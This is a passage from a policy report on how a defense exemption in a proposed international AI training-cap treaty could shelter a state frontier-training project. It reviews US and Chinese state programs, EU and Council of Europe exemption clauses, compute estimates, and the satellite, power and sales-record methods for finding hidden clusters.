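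Under the directive, agencies are to adapt commercial or openly available models where they can. They may develop AI themselves where security or the mission makes those models unsuitable. US policy would therefore already permit an in-house military model, although Trump did not order anyone to build one and the directive does not specify a size.

### A dispute that gave the Pentagon a reason to build its own

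The Pentagon had depended heavily on Anthropic's models for classified work. Anthropic wanted contracts that would bar the military from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged this in court. By September 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the affected classified work to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

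Michael concluded that the Pentagon should buy from several companies, and by May it had agreements with eight of them to use their AI on classified networks. The Pentagon could also have concluded that the government should build its own model, because it would not have to negotiate with a company over how to use it. That is a practical reason to build one even if no rival is racing. Trump's June directive addressed part of this problem by requiring that no company be able to disable a military AI system or change it without the government's approval. Stronger contracts may be enough for the Pentagon as long as several companies near the frontier are willing to sign them.

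The AI tools available to ordinary Pentagon staff do not suggest that the government has a secret lead. One official told Vincent that a paid Claude subscription at home let him do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect a model to his email. His account is some evidence about the department's general progress, but little about secret programs, because most officials would not know of them.

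### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified documents, inside the classified system. The report relies on one unnamed US defense official, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until then, the military had let commercial models read classified documents to answer questions, but the models did not learn from them.

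A copy of a company's model would be combined with classified data in secure, government-accredited data centers. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would rarely see it, and only if they had security clearances. The Pentagon planned to start with a trial on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

The arrangement remains a reported plan. In September, Vincent found versions of frontier models tuned for government users on GenAI.mil, but that does not show that anyone had tuned them on secret data. If the training goes ahead, it would start from a finished model and probably take a small fraction of the computing power used to create it. It would not be frontier training, but it could still exceed the MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of old models. Inspectors would have trouble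 checking this because the data and the resulting weights would be secret.

Of everything the Pentagon is known to be considering, this plan most resembles the move to secure sites that Aschenbrenner predicted. But only a copy of the model would move, and the companies would keep their laboratories, their researchers and control of their main training runs.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee led by Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. Its three vice chairs are Michael, the Pentagon official who managed the break with Anthropic, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super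 Intelligence'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

Trump told the Force to coordinate federal work so that the United States continues to lead in AI, and to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Its main task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond to them. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. The Force must also review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend better responses under existing law. The Wall Street Journal described this charter, and Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarized the Journal's account. Officials told the Journal that the Force would leave companies to manage most of the risk.

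The Force will not operate as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so it fails the test of frontier training. Neither Trump's announcement nor the press accounts of the charter mention a budget, so the Force is not known to have money for anything beyond its own staff.

The Force could matter more later, because Trump can extend its work or hand it to an agency. Its leadership includes officials who buy AI for the military and who direct intelligence collection, and they would be well placed to start a state AGI project if the report recommended one. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," which is close to how Kuiken defended the Commission's proposal. But the charter's reliance on companies suggests that, at least in October, the administration did not want to take over their work.

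### The White House accord

The Force followed an agreement between Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NDTV Profit. The companies promised stronger internal controls and outside safety audits. The Business Times reports in *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* that Trump backed this voluntary approach after rejecting calls for new regulation.

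The accord has no legal force, and its promises apply only to companies. Trump signed it, but he did not commit the Energy Department or the Pentagon to audits. If either trained a frontier model in a government laboratory, the accord would give outsiders no right to examine it. The audit promise might cover a company that trained one under a government contract, but classification could keep the auditor from seeing much.

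### What China has set up

Chinese leaders have openly called for state mobilization behind AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI by using its "new whole-nation system," which concentrates public resources on a national goal. He also asked for a strong focus on applications. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy called "AI Plus," which set targets for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70% of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These are adoption goals, which a country could largely meet with existing models.

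In January 2025, Chinese state-backed investors also created a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. A fund can influence the companies it invests in, but owning shares in a developer gives it far less control than deciding what the developer trains.

AGI also appears in some official Chinese documents. A month after the Politburo's 2023 statement on general AI, the Beijing city government published measures to promote it, including help with computing power and data. The city and the national science ministry also support the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, urged China in 2023 to treat AGI as it had once treated "two bombs, one satellite," the state program that produced its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. He made the proposal as a member of a national advisory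 body and, like the American Commission, had no power to start such a program.

Zhu's institute has state money and an explicit AGI goal, but it is unlikely to run the largest training runs. Zhu has argued for years that general intelligence will come from systems that learn many tasks from little data, and he doubts that ever-larger language models will achieve it. If he is right, a cap on training compute would do little to stop him. Most of China's best-known large models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and these documents do not show that the state directs their training.

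American officials describe China's efforts in more alarming terms, usually without enough evidence. Helberg's claim of a Chinese race to AGI was one example. In the June 2026 directive, Trump wrote that competitors were building military AI with little regard for human oversight, but he did not name a country or give an example. His charge was also about how armed forces use AI, not whether anyone is training a model beyond the scale of today's frontier models.

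Officials may know more than they publish. The White House directive orders Clayton's office to give priority to intelligence on foreign AI, and the findings would normally be secret. A classified Chinese program could also exist without appearing in policy documents. But Trump said at his September meeting with the companies that the United States had "a very big lead," which would be surprising if his intelligence agencies had just found a Chinese project close to AGI.

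### The programs against the four criteria

The entries below are based on public evidence. "Unknown" means the program might meet the criterion, and "none shown" means its public documents describe a different kind of work.

| Program | State money | State direction | Frontier training | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Yes, over $5 billion in announced commitments | Yes | None shown, though the order allows large runs | Mostly public, with room for classified work |
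| Pentagon strategy and June 2026 directive | Yes, total unknown | Yes for military use; companies direct their own training | None shown in the open texts; annexes unknown | Partly classified |
| Reported plan to train on classified data | Unknown | Shared with companies | Probably not, since it would adapt finished models | Yes, if it goes ahead |
| Super Intelligence Force | No published budget | Coordinates policy only | No | Mandate and leaders public |
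| Chinese state programs | Yes | Yes for policy and some institutes; unknown for company training | Unknown | Unknown |

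## How could a defense exemption shelter a frontier training run?

A treaty with a defense exemption would need a test for what counts as defense. Drafters could base the test on who owns a cluster, what the work on it is for, or where it is. They could let each state apply the test to its own clusters or have a treaty body decide. Existing AI laws include examples of several of these choices, although none of those laws caps training.

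### What a state would have to claim

The table shows what a state AGI project would need to claim or prove under each test.

| Basis of the exemption | Claim if the state decides for itself | Evidence a treaty body would want |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The armed forces or an intelligence agency own or lease the chips | Purchase records, leases, and who controls access |
| Purpose | The model will serve defense or national security | Training data, code, planned users, and reasons to think the use will stay military |
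| Site | The chips are at a listed military site | The site's boundaries, the number of chips, and links to computers elsewhere |

Ownership is the easiest test to satisfy because a government can buy the chips. Knowing who owns them reveals nothing about the model. The test can also be hard to apply. In the United States, contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The government owns Los Alamos, for example, but Triad National Security operates it. An exemption for computers that the government owns would cover Los Alamos, while one for computers that the armed forces operate might not. A technology company could also sell a cluster to the defense ministry and keep running it with the same staff.

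A site test would exempt data centers on an agreed list of military bases and intelligence facilities. Other states could check a building's location by satellite without learning what software runs inside. But a state could fill a listed site with new chips and let a civilian laboratory train its model on them remotely. A limit on the number of chips at each site would help, but enforcing it would require counting them.

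Under a purpose test, the state would have to claim that its project served defense or national security. The US commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI has already made that argument, so American officials could repeat it instead of inventing a cover story, and they might well believe it.

If the state applies the test itself, it can exempt a training run just by claiming that the run qualifies. Other governments may suspect that the claim is false, but they have no right to see the evidence. A treaty body could demand that evidence, which includes much of what a state running a secret program would want to hide.

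The MIRI draft gives this kind of power to its technical body, whose list of purposes for runs above the cap ends with "other activities deemed safe." A defense ministry could apply under that clause, because the test is safety, regardless of who owns the computers. But Scher and colleagues leave an applicant little secrecy. Reviewers may examine training data and code on site, including classified data, but may not remove storage devices. The technical body can refuse a run if the state does not give its staff enough access. Because the United States and China each have a veto, either country's AGI project would need its main rival's consent.

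### The EU's exclusion for military systems

The scope of a defense exemption can depend heavily on how its purpose test is worded, as in the European Union's AI Act. The Act regulates AI mainly as a product, and most of its duties begin when a company sells a system or someone puts it to use. Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems that people market, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exclusion covers any type of entity, including private contractors. It applies only "where and in so far" as the purpose is military or security-related, so a system can be only partly exempt.

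The word "exclusively" stops a company from escaping the Act by finding one military customer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation, a system with both a military and a civilian purpose falls within the Act, and its provider must comply. The armed forces may still use that system for military purposes without following the Act, and the same applies when they adopt a product that a company built for civilians.

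The Act applies to a military system once anyone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily, and whoever puts it to that use must bring it into compliance. This is sensible for a law on products, because most of the harm it aims to prevent comes from their use. A company can test the system, write the missing documentation and arrange human oversight before any civilian uses it. A training cap cannot work this way, because the state has already trained the model by the time anyone proposes a civilian use.

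The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes," according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). The final exclusion adds national security and no longer mentions development. Negotiators settled it late in their talks, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog. The Council of the EU (2024), which represents member governments, said negotiators had adjusted the wording to match recent EU laws on cybersecurity and data. So the clause probably reflects a general settlement about national security, and it is weak evidence of what European governments think about large military training runs.

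The EU AI Act does not cover research and development before a system or model reaches the market, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. Article 2(1), as reproduced on INNOQ's *Article 2* page, also lists general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems and covers providers that put such models on the EU market. A defense ministry that trained a model for its own use could therefore argue, without invoking the military exclusion, that it was still developing the model and had not put it on the market.

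A training treaty that borrowed the EU clause would have to reword it to cover training, perhaps by exempting models that a state trains exclusively for military purposes. Whether a run qualified would then depend on what officials intended during training, which is much harder to check than whether a company has sold a product.

The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, but the EU's Court of Justice decides how to interpret the exclusion. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis from the Amsterdam research institute IViR, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier rulings and that a future judgment might narrow it. In 2020, for example, the court held that EU privacy law applied when Britain ordered telecom companies to hand over data about their customers' communications, even though Britain cited national security. The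 analysis also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing and is still covered by the Act.

The European Commission wants the Act's exclusions read narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) acknowledges that its advice is not binding, and only the court can interpret the Act with authority. A treaty between the United States and China would probably have no such court, so the same wording would restrain them less than it restrains France or Germany.

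### National security and national defense in the Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) treats national security and national defense differently. The Council is a human-rights organization separate from the EU, and its Convention commits states to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention does not limit training or provide for inspectors.

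Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. The exemption requires these activities to respect international law, including human rights, and the state's own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes defense without offering that choice or setting any condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

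The history of the defense sentence partly explains the difference. In its explanatory report on the Convention, the Council of Europe (2024) traces the sentence to its own statute, which has kept defense off its agenda since 1949. The report adds that other international law still applies to military AI. The drafters were respecting the limits of their organization, so Article 3(4) doesn't show that they considered military AI safe.

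An intelligence agency that ran an AGI project would rely on Article 3(2) and would at least have to say that it respected human rights, while a defense ministry could rely on Article 3(4) and would not have to say this. The Convention defines neither national security nor national defense, so a government that wanted as few duties as possible would put the project under its defense ministry.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption," but that description fits Article 3(4) better because Article 3(2) has a condition. The European Commission took this condition seriously, writing in its proposal for the EU to join the Convention (available on EU Monitor) that security activities must follow human-rights law "in any case." But such a condition offers less protection when nobody has the right to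 inspect the activity.

"Related to" is also a looser test than the EU's "exclusively." The explanatory report would narrow it by keeping dual-use systems, which have both civilian and security uses, under the Convention to the extent that a state intends them for non-security purposes. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation, and this reading again depends on the state's intentions.

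A frontier training run might not need either clause. Article 3(3) leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The drafters expected such a system to comply in principle once it was released, including in how it had been designed and developed. This goes further than the EU recital because it applies to the system's past development. If a training treaty had the same rule, a model trained with 500 times the permitted FLOP could never comply, and the state would have to keep it from civilians. That might deter a project with commercial aims, but a government that wanted the model for its armed forces would lose little.

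### American laws and proposals

American rules on frontier AI mostly exclude the federal government, so whether they cover a project depends, in effect, on who owns it. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It has no general exemption for defense work, but several of its provisions accommodate it. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Developers may redact their published documents to protect national security. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

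That last provision could help a state AGI project. Working for the Pentagon would not by itself exempt a contractor from SB 53, but the Pentagon could write contract terms that conflict with the law, such as a ban on disclosing that the model exists. A federal laboratory would be even better protected, since the Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations directly. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also places its duties on developers. Neither law limits the size of a training run, so a company could obey both and still train a model hundreds of times larger than the MIRI draft allows.

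President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and large computing clusters, to the Commerce Department. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect. A defense contractor would probably have had to report too. But the reports went only to the US government, which would already know about its own AGI project, so China would have learned nothing from them.

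A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 has a similar weakness. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for evaluation. The department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories and would be a natural place for a state AGI project, so it might end up evaluating its own model.

### Why purpose is a poor test for general models

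Many military AI systems have an obvious purpose. For example, a program that identifies submarines is trained on sonar recordings and does only that job. Most such systems need far less than 10^24 FLOP to train, so they could stay under the cap without an exemption.

A general model has no specifically military purpose during most of its training. Pre-training involves the same computations whoever orders the run, and developers usually adapt the model to particular work later. The Pentagon has used commercial models for classified work, and a model trained by an army could plan deliveries for a retailer, translate intercepted messages, write software or help design a weapon.

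A purpose test can therefore exempt an AGI project even when everyone is honest. Suppose a defense ministry says it needs a model to manage military supplies. The model would have to read reports, write programs, plan several weeks ahead and adjust when a bridge is closed. A model that did all this well would also be useful for AI research, and making it better at logistics would probably make it better at research too.

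Inspectors could look for military material in the training data, but finding it would do little to settle whether the run was for defense. If a ministry added 15 billion tokens of classified documents, roughly 100,000 long books, to a dataset the size of Llama 3.1-405B's, they would make up about 0.1% of it. The ministry could cite these documents as proof of a military purpose, and a suspicious rival could cite the other 99.9% of the data as evidence against it.

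A treaty could instead base the exemption on who uses the finished model, and require the model to stay on military networks. This is a reasonable rule about use and might limit the commercial rewards of an exempt run, but it would not stop the state from building AGI for its armed forces. The MIRI draft presumes that any unauthorized run above its limits aims at superintelligence, so a state cannot defend the run by describing a harmless purpose. A purpose-based defense exemption would let states use that defense again.

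### A hypothetical run on 10,000 chips

Suppose a treaty has the MIRI draft's cap but exempts defense work from the cap, declarations and inspections, and each state decides for itself what counts as defense. A state could then put 10,000 H100-equivalents in a military data center and classify them as computers for intelligence analysis.

The speed of 10^15 useful FLOP per second that Scher and colleagues use for an H100 assumes FP8, a compact 8-bit number format, and 50% of the chip's maximum speed. At that rate, the cluster performs

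10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip = 10^19 FLOP per second.

The time to reach the cap is

10^24 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

A run the size of Grok 4's would take

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP per second = 50 million seconds, or about 19 months.

With ten times as many chips, each run would take a tenth of the time.

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
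|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4 | 19 months | 2 months |

These times are somewhat optimistic. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B in a 16-bit format, which halves an H100's maximum speed, and its chips ran at about 40% of that reduced maximum. At Meta's rate, every run in the table would take two and a half times as long. The smaller cluster would pass the cap in about three days and match Grok 4 in four years, while the larger one would match it in about five months.

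The state could describe the cluster's main use truthfully and still use it for a training run above the cap. If intelligence analysts used the cluster 95% of the time, the remaining 5% would come to about 18 days a year. At the faster rate, that is enough for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16 times the cap.

A state with 10,000 chips could break the cap almost at once, but it could not quickly repeat the largest known training run. If better methods kept reducing the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, then after one year the state could match Grok 4's capability with about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips a little over six months. The MIRI draft restricts the research that produces such gains, so that shorter time would depend on whether the exemption covered research as well as training.

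An exempt run might not give the state a better model than its rivals have. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be illegal for anyone without the exemption, but the resulting model might be worse than a pre-treaty model the state could already rent or download. To gain a clear lead, the state would need a much larger run, better methods, or both.

### What contractors would add

The hypothetical state would probably hire an AI company to do the training, because companies employ most of the people who know how. The EU and Council of Europe clauses would both allow this, since their security exclusions do not depend on who does the work. This makes sense because a ministry that depended on contractors would gain almost nothing from an exemption that only soldiers and civil servants could use.

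But a contractor also has other customers. Its engineers would learn which data and settings work at a scale its competitors are not allowed to attempt, and they would use that knowledge in the company's civilian products even if the model never left the military site. Security rules could forbid copying files, but the engineers would still remember which experiments had failed.

Shared computers would cause a separate problem. If the exemption applied to any computers under a defense contract, a company could lease part of a commercial data center to the defense ministry for two months, and inspectors would have no right to enter until the lease ended and the chips returned to ordinary work under the treaty. The MIRI draft forbids owners of small, undeclared groups of chips from rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, but that rule would not apply here because the chips would stay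 in place.

Drafters could require exempt chips to stay in a separate building with no connection to commercial computers. The ministry would lose some flexibility. A sudden transfer of chips would be easier to notice, though the separation would not reveal what the ministry trained inside.

### What happens when the model leaves the military

Releasing an exempt model to civilians later would not prove that its original military purpose was false. A government might have good reasons to share the model, since the public paid for it and hospitals or manufacturers might benefit. The United States similarly opened the military's GPS satellites to civilian users.

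A defense exemption would weaken the treaty's cap on training. If the treaty had no rule on release, a defense ministry could train models that companies may not train and then license them to those companies. The national AI industry would get most of the benefit of an exemption meant for the armed forces. If the treaty required approval before release, the state could still train first and seek permission once a popular and useful product existed. A complete ban on release would remove this temptation and leave the model with the military.

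Even a complete ban might not keep the model's abilities in military hands, because developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with its much larger reasoning model. Suppose a contractor used as many examples from an exempt model, each 5,000 word-pieces long, to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and went through them twice. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this would take

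6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

A contractor could train a small model on an exempt model's answers with less than a sixth of the compute at which the MIRI draft begins to require reports. The small model would acquire only some of the larger one's abilities, but the contractor could sell it without reporting a training run. Drafters could prevent this by forbidding civilian training on an exempt model's answers, or by adding the FLOP of the exempt run to the total of any model trained on them. Inspectors would then have to trace where a company's training data came from, and some of it would be classified.

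## How large would a secret project be, and would others find it?

A state could train a model above the cap in a building no other government knew about, or in a well-known military data center that inspectors may not enter. Satellites, sales records and informants can help find a hidden building, but they are much less useful against a military data center whose location is already known.

Under the MIRI draft, finding the building that houses an undeclared cluster is nearly enough to establish a violation, because the cluster breaks the treaty regardless of what it was computing. With a full defense exemption, the owner could admit that the cluster exists and refuse entry, and the rival would not know whether anyone was training a large model there.

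Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty enforcement into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and monitoring those in known facilities. In their scheme, once someone finds a hidden cluster, it either comes under monitoring or the state dismantles it, but a defense exemption removes that step.

Even when a civilian data center's location is known, outsiders may not be able to tell who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that this Nebraska data center has computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips and 237 megawatts of power for its computers, but it marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it."

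### How large a state project could become

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how large a US project could become by the end of 2027. They assumed, but did not predict, that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips, and spend the same share of national income as the United States spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo program. That share was 0.8%, twice the Manhattan Project's, and it comes to about $244 billion a year today.

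They assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80% of the money going to hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. A training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on all of that hardware would then reach

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

The 0.4 is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that the run achieves, and the 2 is the gain from using an 8-bit number format instead of a 16-bit one.

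Berg and Ho checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave about 27 million H100-equivalents. They thought these chips could do roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29 FLOP, lies between the two results. It is about 400 times the estimate for Grok 4 and 200,000 times the MIRI draft's cap.

Berg and Ho's project would be far larger than any cluster of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest, the Grok developer's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the project would need 24 times as many. The US government is not known to have started such a project, so a government effort by the end of 2027 no longer looks realistic. Berg and Ho also warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that each large increase in scale needs test runs that take time. But a government could merge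 the country's existing computing resources without building anything, and they found that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

Berg and Ho estimated that the full project would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. This may be too low, because they assumed 40% utilization, while Epoch AI now says that large AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their power capacity. Adjusting for that alone would raise the estimate to 11–15 GW. They thought the United States could supply 7.4 GW, since companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027 and the government could give the project priority.

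Rivals could hardly miss construction on that scale. Hiding is only a realistic option for something much smaller.

### How much power a smaller site would need

Inspectors outside a building may be able to see signs of the electricity its chips use, even though they can't see the chips. The original Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 chips in March 2025 and needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An H100 itself uses 700 watts, and the rest goes to the servers, network and cooling. At this rate, 10,000 chips need about 15 MW and 100,000 need about 150 MW.

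Other estimates are a little lower. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 10 MW for 10,000. A large site would be easy to spot at either figure, but the difference matters for sites near the limit of what satellites can detect.

Newer chips also do more work per watt. Colossus 2 has 946 MW for its computers, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, the computers in a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 4.4 MW. People enforcing a treaty that counts H100-equivalents would therefore have to detect the same computing power from a smaller electricity load each year.

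### What size of site others could find

Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These estimates are informed judgments and don't come from an actual search for hidden clusters.

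Koopmanschap and Barten reached a similar limit in July 2026, concluding that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that detection gets much harder below that size. They relied partly on a small test of a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer had built to find data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

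Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on this one analysis, and four missed sites is a very small sample. The test also measured how well a program recognizes data centers whose owners were not trying to hide them. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources, but they could also face a government working against them. If a state conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. MIRI's paper sounds more confident about finding sites of this size.

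| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power at the rate of the original Colossus | Scher and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody is hiding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Hard to hide | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Probably possible to find | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Unclear | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | Quite difficult below this size | Nothing distinctive outside |

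The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much computing power a whole country could divert across all its sites. Its scenario *Plan A* imagines a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. A reader discussing the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quoted its estimate that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation." The estimate assumes that both governments are competent. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Colossus 2 has because the scenario is set in a future with many more chips.

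Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The same percentages of that total would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. A project at the top of that range could repeat today's largest training runs in weeks.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the AI Futures Project's work more optimistically, reporting that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Both descriptions can be right, since the missing 1.5% could still make up a large cluster. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. Its estimate comes from a model, so it can't confirm the MIRI authors' judgments, but it suggests that a treaty could account for nearly all chips and still leave enough for a serious project.

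### What inspectors would look for

Cooling equipment is often the best clue in a satellite image. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that chillers at large sites are hard to hide and that analysts can estimate a site's capacity fairly closely by combining images with permits and hardware specifications. Inspectors could also look for electrical substations and heat.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain how cooling equipment can reveal a cluster of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but gives off about 10 MW of heat, enough to justify large cooling towers. A row of towers beside a building that small stands out, since only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cluster of 1,000 is harder to spot because it can use the same kind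 of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 needs only the packaged air-conditioning units found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, which makes them especially useful between rivals. Inspectors would have to look often, though. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its original Colossus data center in just over four months, when even 16 months would normally be very fast. That is not much longer than the 90 days the MIRI draft allows between updates of the chip register.

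Electricity records offer a second check. AI data centers use a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors should visit any site with unusually high consumption, and that governments would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. But the power company has to cooperate, and a state suspected of running a secret project may control the power company.

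High power consumption does not by itself identify an AI cluster. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which they warned was probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Power records can give inspectors a list of places to visit, but a defense exemption could stop them from visiting the military ones.

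Sales records can reveal clusters that are too small for a satellite to pick out. The MIRI proposal is to collect several years of records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies, then compare them with the clusters each state declares. International inspectors could check samples instead of reading everything. Data centers need specialized equipment besides chips, and Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that its suppliers' documents could also point to hidden sites.

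Epoch AI used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Locating the chips is much harder. The data centers Epoch had identified held only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million chips in one place would need as much power as the largest known AI data centers. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

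New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the search for hidden clusters is mostly a one-time job when the treaty begins. But if a defense exemption let the armed forces buy chips outside the register, the stock of unmonitored chips would keep growing and inspectors would have to keep searching.

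### Staff and whistleblowers

A large cluster needs AI researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers. Any of them might talk to an inspector, and a news report or social media post can also reveal a construction project. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs and sales records as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but rate satellites as very useful only for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

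Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that governments will probably sign such a treaty only if many people fear advanced AI, and that some people working on a secret project would share that fear. This is plausible, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so MIRI's rating for the smallest clusters seems generous. A secret service can also choose discreet staff. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, though they expect even a carefully divided project to involve many people.

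A defense exemption would weaken whistleblowing more than any other source of evidence. Under the MIRI draft, a technician who reports a hidden training run is reporting a treaty violation and is promised protection. If the run is exempt, the technician would be revealing a lawful military secret and might go to prison.

### Why the size that matters keeps shrinking

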